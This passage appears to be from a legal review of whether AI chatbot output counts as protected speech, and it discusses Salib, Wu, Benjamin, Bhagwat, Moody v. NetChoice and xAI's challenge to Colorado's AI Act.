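A lenient test for laws restricting pathogen instructions would also apply to laws restricting answers about politics. Barthold warns that if AI output isn't protected, the government could dictate what chatbots must say and what they can't. He compares the result to the Soviet library in Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, where books disappear and return rewritten, except that officials could rewrite a chatbot's answers faster and without anyone noticing.

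Salib can reply that his approach still requires a genuine reason other than dislike of an idea. But his discussion of racist output shows that this limit is uncertain. The Court upheld the statute in *Kleindienst*, which singled out people who advocated communism. Read broadly, that decision would let the government ban one viewpoint from chatbots if it could point to some concrete harm. Salib suspects that the Court may have gone that far only because the case involved immigration and national security, and he advises cautious lawmakers to ban all threats rather than only racist ones.

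Salib is more confident about laws against false output, because he thinks safeguards such as the actual malice rule don't apply when the speaker has no rights. Suppose a state bans false chatbot answers about the rent control measure in the earlier example. Much of what the voter wants to know is a forecast of costs, and the officials who enforce the ban may support the measure. Salib tells lawmakers to regulate factual accuracy but not opinion. A forecast is hard to classify as one or the other, though, and a court applying a lenient test may not look closely at how officials classified it. His answer to Barthold is therefore much stronger for output about pathogens than for output about elections.

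### Sorting human from machine text

A rule that protects human writing but not machine output may also require someone to tell the two apart. Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, gives the example of a campaign volunteer who tells an AI agent to promote a candidate. Weeks later, the agent is still writing and publishing posts that the volunteer hasn't read. If a state requires labels on machine-made election messages but exempts those that a person wrote or adopted, it has to decide whether that one instruction counts as adoption.

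No available tool can determine that. OpenAI withdrew its detector of AI text in 2023 because it was inaccurate, and researchers have found that detectors wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers more often than writing by others. A file's recorded history may show that someone used an AI program, but not whether anyone endorses the words. A credential proving that an account belongs to a real person doesn't show who wrote its posts. Branum expects platforms and governments to resort to identity checks anyway, which would burden people who want to speak anonymously.

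A court might treat that burden leniently. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld age checks for online sexual material under intermediate scrutiny, because the burden on adults was incidental to keeping the material from minors. Branum fears that a state could require identity checks for everyone who posts and defend them as incidental to regulating unprotected machine text.

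The pathogen law avoids most of this problem. It applies to a known company for text its own model generates, so nobody has to trace an anonymous post. Branum concedes that laws about known chatbot providers, the kind Salib's article is about, don't need such sorting. Salib's distinction between generating a text and adopting it would also protect people who publish AI text after reading it. It is unclear how the distinction applies to the volunteer's agent, which generates and publishes a post before anyone could adopt it.

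### Bhagwat on dangerous details

Bhagwat and Salib both ask who is speaking, but for different reasons. Salib looks for a person with constitutional rights, while Bhagwat thinks speech connects a speaker to an audience and matters most for self-government. Bhagwat has not been shown to accept Salib's conclusion, and his earlier work suggests a way to uphold the pathogen law without relying on it.

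In *Details* (2012), Bhagwat asks whether true facts deserve the same First Amendment treatment as ideas. The law professor Paul Horwitz, reviewing a 2011 draft for Jotwell, reports that Bhagwat's answer depends on how much the facts contribute to public debate. In Horwitz's account, Bhagwat thinks instructions for criminal or dangerous behaviour usually contribute little. He argues that courts should strongly protect facts at the core of public discourse and apply intermediate scrutiny to the rest, without requiring the government to show that harm is imminent.

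Bhagwat reaches this result without denying that facts are speech. In a companion article, *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2012), he says that precedent overwhelmingly treats the disclosure of information as speech. He cites a case in which a federal appeals court accepted that computer code for copying encrypted DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it.

Presumably, he could treat a chatbot's pathogen instructions as speech and still uphold the law. The instructions tell one user how to do something dangerous and add little to public debate, so the law would face intermediate scrutiny, as it would under Salib's tool category. The chatbot's answers to the voter about rent control would keep the strongest protection, which they might not get under Salib's theory. A court wouldn't have to separate human from machine text, because the same test would apply to a printed manual.

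The first difficulty is that Bhagwat would still need a speaker before he could call the instructions speech, and he wrote *Details* years before companies built chatbots on large language models. The second is that he thinks scientific and technical details are often central to democratic debate. Someone who asks a chatbot how risky a local laboratory's virus research is may need some of the facts that the law restricts. Horwitz doubts that such facts are worth less to the public than opinions, since opinions are plentiful and depend on good facts.

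## Wu: when a machine's output is a tool and not speech

Salib would give AI output some First Amendment protection even when it works only as a tool. In *Machine Speech* (2013), Columbia law professor Tim Wu argued that courts usually give tools no such protection. He was writing about search results, book recommendations and spoken directions, years before generative AI. Companies such as Google and Verizon had begun to answer lawsuits by claiming that some of what their software did automatically was speech, and Wu asked when courts should agree.

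Wu objected to the simple answer that the First Amendment covers any output that conveys a message its audience understands, because he thought it covered far too much. A car alarm's program determines whether someone may be stealing the car, and everyone nearby understands the alarm, but nobody thinks the Constitution protects it. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute quotes his warning that computers make "trillions of invisible decisions" each day, any of which might become protected speech.

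### Functionality

Wu borrowed the functionality rule from intellectual property law. A car engine can look as intricate as a metal sculpture, but copyright doesn't protect it as one, because engineers designed it to power a car. The rule stops people from using a law for purposes unrelated to its goals. Wu found a similar rule in First Amendment cases, though courts rarely state it.

Wu's exclusion from speech protection applies first to carriers and conduits, such as telephone companies and couriers, which move or transform other people's words without choosing them. Wu adds the Royal Typewriter Company, which had no say in the story of *The Sun Also Rises*, though Hemingway may have written it on a Royal machine. By contrast, the Supreme Court treated cable operators as speakers in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) because they choose which channels to offer. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006),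 it held that law schools were not speaking when they hosted military recruiters whose policies they opposed, partly because nobody was likely to attribute the recruiters' message to the schools. Wu concludes that a speaker knowingly selects material and identifies with it. Carriers do neither, and they usually bear no legal responsibility for what they carry.

The rule also applies to communicative tools, in which the information itself performs a task. Wu's main example is the navigational chart. The federal appeals court that protected the publisher of the mushroom encyclopedia distinguished such charts from books and compared them to a compass. Wu relates tools to what philosophers call speech acts, words that do something merely by being spoken. Examples are saying "kill" to a trained attack dog and accepting an offer, which creates a contract.

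The precedents on tools are weaker than those on carriers. In the cases Wu cites on defective charts, courts considered the claims without analysing the First Amendment, and one court declined to address it because nobody had raised it earlier. Wu admits that courts have seldom explained why they leave such communications outside the First Amendment. The courts may have been silent because the rule was settled, or only because the lawyers never made the argument.

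Wu distinguishes tools from "speech products", such as newspapers, blog posts and modern video games, mainly by the maker's purpose. The maker of a speech product wants to convey ideas or influence an audience, while the designer of a tool has to make it work for the user, which leaves little room for the designer's own ideas.

A medium's classification can change. In 1915 the Supreme Court held that films were merely a business and left them outside the First Amendment, but in 1952 it reversed itself because films had become an important way to communicate ideas. Video games went through a similar change between the arcade games of the 1980s and a Supreme Court decision in 2011. Wu's classification of 2013 software therefore can't settle how courts should treat a chatbot.

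Wu also makes an exception to functionality when the government is trying to suppress ideas. He thinks the First Amendment then applies even to communications it would not otherwise cover. An arsonist who burns down a rival's house can't plead free speech, but prosecuting someone for burning a flag at a protest immediately raises a First Amendment question. Wu expects judges would see the same question if Congress ordered Google to demote websites that criticise Congress.

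### Benjamin's reply

Stuart Benjamin, a law professor at Duke, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Algorithms and Speech* (2013), published in the same issue of the law review. He read Supreme Court precedent as covering automated decisions whenever they convey a substantive message, and he saw no way to exclude them without drawing an arbitrary line or changing much of First Amendment law. In his introduction, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Prof. Stuart Benjamin on Algorithms and Speech*, he suggests that Wu's answer may come partly from worry that the First Amendment will obstruct too much regulation. Benjamin would address that worry with narrower limits. For example, he would consider denying coverage to editorial decisions that readers can't see and haven't been told about.

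Wu replied that Benjamin had described what the Supreme Court says but not what courts do. A political assassination sends a message that everyone understands, but no court treats it as speech. He also argued that if a search ranking conveys an idea because Google wants it to be useful, then the design of his coffeemaker conveys an idea too.

Generative AI changes the disagreement between Wu and Benjamin. In a 2014 review for Jotwell, Margot Kaminski reports that Benjamin's test requires a human who intends to communicate. He suggested that coverage might no longer be appropriate once a program stops being someone's tool and becomes an artificial intelligence with only a thin connection to a human speaker. So Wu would exclude some output because it is a tool, while Benjamin might exclude output from a program that has stopped being anyone's tool. Kaminski objected that censoring a "Tolstoy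 Bot" would deprive readers just as censoring Tolstoy would.

### Search results, driving directions and a political essay

Wu is fairly clear that a ranked list of search results is a tool and not speech. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), Google had demoted the clients of a firm that promised to raise websites in its rankings. A federal trial court held that the rankings were opinions and had full constitutional protection. Wu calls this reasoning hopelessly broad, since a will also expresses an opinion about the writer's relatives. Volokh and Donald Falk had argued in a 2012 paper for Google that its results resemble a newspaper's front page. Wu answers that a newspaper endorses its articles and often commissions them, whereas Google indexes pages to find what the user wants and neither endorses them nor takes responsibility for them.

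He makes exceptions for material that Google produces itself and for some specially curated searches. Not all courts have agreed with him about other search results. According to another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a federal court in New York later protected the Chinese search engine Baidu against activists who said it had removed their pro-democracy websites from its results at the Chinese government's request.

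Directions are an easier case. Wu discusses a woman who sued Google, claiming that its walking directions led her onto a freeway where a car hit her. Google argued that the directions were speech, and the court avoided the question. Wu would have rejected the argument because directions help someone get from one place to another and are much like commands. The same reasoning applies if a chatbot sends a driver onto a closed bridge. But if a state banned chatbots from giving directions to a protest, the state's motive would raise a First Amendment issue.

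A political essay is much harder to classify. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for 800 words in favour of rent control. The essay defends a policy and could change a reader's mind, which is what the Supreme Court valued in films. But the company isn't trying to persuade anyone about rents, since its chatbot would write the opposite essay for a landlord. Nobody at the company chose these arguments or knows the essay exists. In *Speech Certainty*, Austin and Levy (2025) develop a related principle for machine learning, under which the First Amendment does not protect speech that a speaker does not know he has said.

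The essay is speech when judged by its content, although the company's purpose makes the chatbot look like a tool. The typewriter comparison doesn't resolve the conflict, because Royal supplied none of Hemingway's words.

Wu's closest example to a chatbot is an automated concierge. A program that recommends restaurants using only the customer's past choices is a tool, because it tells her what she already wants, but one that reflects its programmer's snobbish preference for French cooking is probably speech. Applied to chatbots, this distinction would give more protection to a company that builds in a strong political slant than to one that tries to be balanced, which is an odd result for anyone who values free speech because it benefits readers.

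Many laws would not force a court to decide whether a machine's output is a tool or speech. A ban on essays supporting rent control has an obvious censorial motive, and the earlier example of a ban on answers about the ballot measure probably does too. Wu says that a challenge to censored search results would rest mainly on the rights of users and of the people whose websites the state had blocked. A chatbot's answer has no such author, so the challenge would depend more on the user's rights. Functionality matters most for laws without a censorial motive, such as ordinary negligence law or a rule that companies test their models.

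### *Moody v. NetChoice*

The Supreme Court considered the Florida and Texas laws on content moderation in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It sent both cases back because the lower courts had misapplied the rules for challenging a whole statute at once. But Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion also explained how the First Amendment applies to feeds on services such as Facebook and YouTube. Bhagwat (2025) sets out her reasoning in *Social Media Platforms as Common Carriers*, a chapter of *Killing the Messenger*. A platform that compiles other people's posts is engaging in expression, even if it rejects only a few of them. It doesn't matter whether users attribute the posts to the platform. A state can't override the platform's choices to create a better balance of opinions.

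This weakens Wu's argument about search engines, which relied partly on the fact that nobody treats a website's words as Google's. It doesn't refute him, because the majority was discussing feeds that apply a platform's own content standards. Kagan expressly set aside feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave online, and those feeds look much like Wu's concierge that tells the customer about herself.

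Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about automation. If people at a company decide to remove posts supporting a particular candidate and write an algorithm to find them, she thought, the First Amendment protects that decision even though software does most of the deleting. She was less sure about a company that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and relies on a large language model to determine which ones qualify. She asked, without answering, whether a human being with First Amendment rights had then made an expressive choice. The rent control essay is at least as difficult, since the model selects what goes into it as well as what is left out.

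### xAI's suit against Colorado

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has asked a court to find expressive choices earlier in the process, when people build the model. It sued on April 9, 2026 to block Colorado's AI Act, which requires safeguards against discrimination when AI systems help make decisions about, for example, jobs and healthcare. The law also requires developers to disclose how they evaluate and reduce that risk, and businesses that use the systems to carry out annual impact assessments, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

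xAI argues that developing a model is itself an "expressive act". As JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports, the company says that the law would make it change the training data and standing instructions of its chatbot, Grok, to fit the state's views on fairness and race. It cites *Moody* and *303 Creative v. Elenis*, the 2023 decision that protected a web designer from having to create wedding websites for same-sex couples. The Cato Institute (2026) makes a similar argument, comparing a developer's choices to those of a newspaper's editorial board.

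Much of Colorado's AI Act concerns uses that Wu would probably call functional. When an employer uses a model to score job applicants, the score helps the employer choose whom to hire. The developer may have made hundreds of choices in building the system, but under Wu's approach those choices don't make the score speech, just as an engineer's design choices don't make a car alarm's sound speech. xAI's better argument under this approach is about the state's motive. According to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026), the company alleges that Colorado wants to embed its "preferred views" in AI systems. If a court found that this was the law's real purpose, the fact that it regulates functional uses would not protect it from a First Amendment challenge.

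xAI also says it built Grok to follow evidence and reason without regard to political correctness. The first half of that claim resembles Google's wish to be useful, which Wu thought was not enough. The second half sounds more like the opinionated concierge. It helps xAI more when Grok discusses race than when a model ranks applicants for a warehouse job.

In spring 2026 the suit was at an early stage. xAI had asked for a preliminary injunction to stop Colorado from enforcing the law during the case, and the US Justice Department had joined the challenge (Proskauer, *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, 2026). The law was then due to take effect on June 30.

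### Bhagwat on editorial rights

Before *Moody*, Bhagwat argued in "Do Platforms Have Editorial Rights?" (2021) that social media companies should have substantial rights to choose what they carry and display, though probably fewer than print newspapers have.

Bhagwat (2022) starts from a distinction close to Wu's in *Why Social Media Platforms Are Not Common Carriers*. He argues that a communications carrier is indifferent to content, because its customers choose both the message and where it goes. Florida and Texas complained that platforms favoured some messages over others. To Bhagwat, that complaint shows that platforms are not carriers. He adds that a legislature can't remove a business's First Amendment rights by relabelling it. He cites *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court let the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade exclude a group even though state courts had classed the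 parade as a public accommodation.

Bhagwat bases editorial rights on his democratic theory. In the 2025 chapter, he argues that public debate benefits when outlets such as Fox News and CNN can offer coherent and different perspectives, and that citizens rather than the state should choose among them. He therefore gives the strongest protection to a platform's right to include legal material that the government dislikes. He is more flexible about the right to exclude. The state might require a platform to show polling hours or emergency shelter locations, provided the platform can say the notice came from the government. Email and direct messaging may be close enough to telephone service for the state to regulate them as carriers.

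Wu would protect less than Bhagwat. In 2013 he compared Twitter's handling of tweets to a typewriter company's relationship with its customers' manuscripts. They differ partly because Twitter changed. Bhagwat notes that it began with an "anything goes" approach and later moderated heavily. They also disagree in principle, because Wu looks for a company that identifies with the material it selects and Bhagwat doesn't require that. Bhagwat would protect a company that arranges its feed just to keep users engaged, since the First Amendment covers entertainment as well as politics. By the same reasoning he could probably protect search rankings, since a search company isn't indifferent to the pages it ranks. His 2025 chapter doesn't cite Wu or discuss Barrett's concurrence or AI.

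His reasoning applies only partly to newly generated text. He describes editorial rights as separate from "pure speech", and mostly discusses them as rights over other people's posts. A state that makes a platform delete a post also silences the person who wrote it, but a chatbot's answer has no human author to silence. The company doesn't need editorial rights to defend an answer that is its own speech, and otherwise it may not be editing anyone's speech.

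The extension is more plausible for the rules a company gives its chatbot, such as which subjects to refuse and which sources to trust. Those rules shape a distinctive product, and users can choose between Grok and its competitors much as they choose between news channels. On that view, Bhagwat might object if Colorado dictated how Grok discusses race. He would probably object less to the duty to disclose how xAI tests for discrimination, because he accepts that states may require platforms to disclose their moderation practices if the burden isn't serious.
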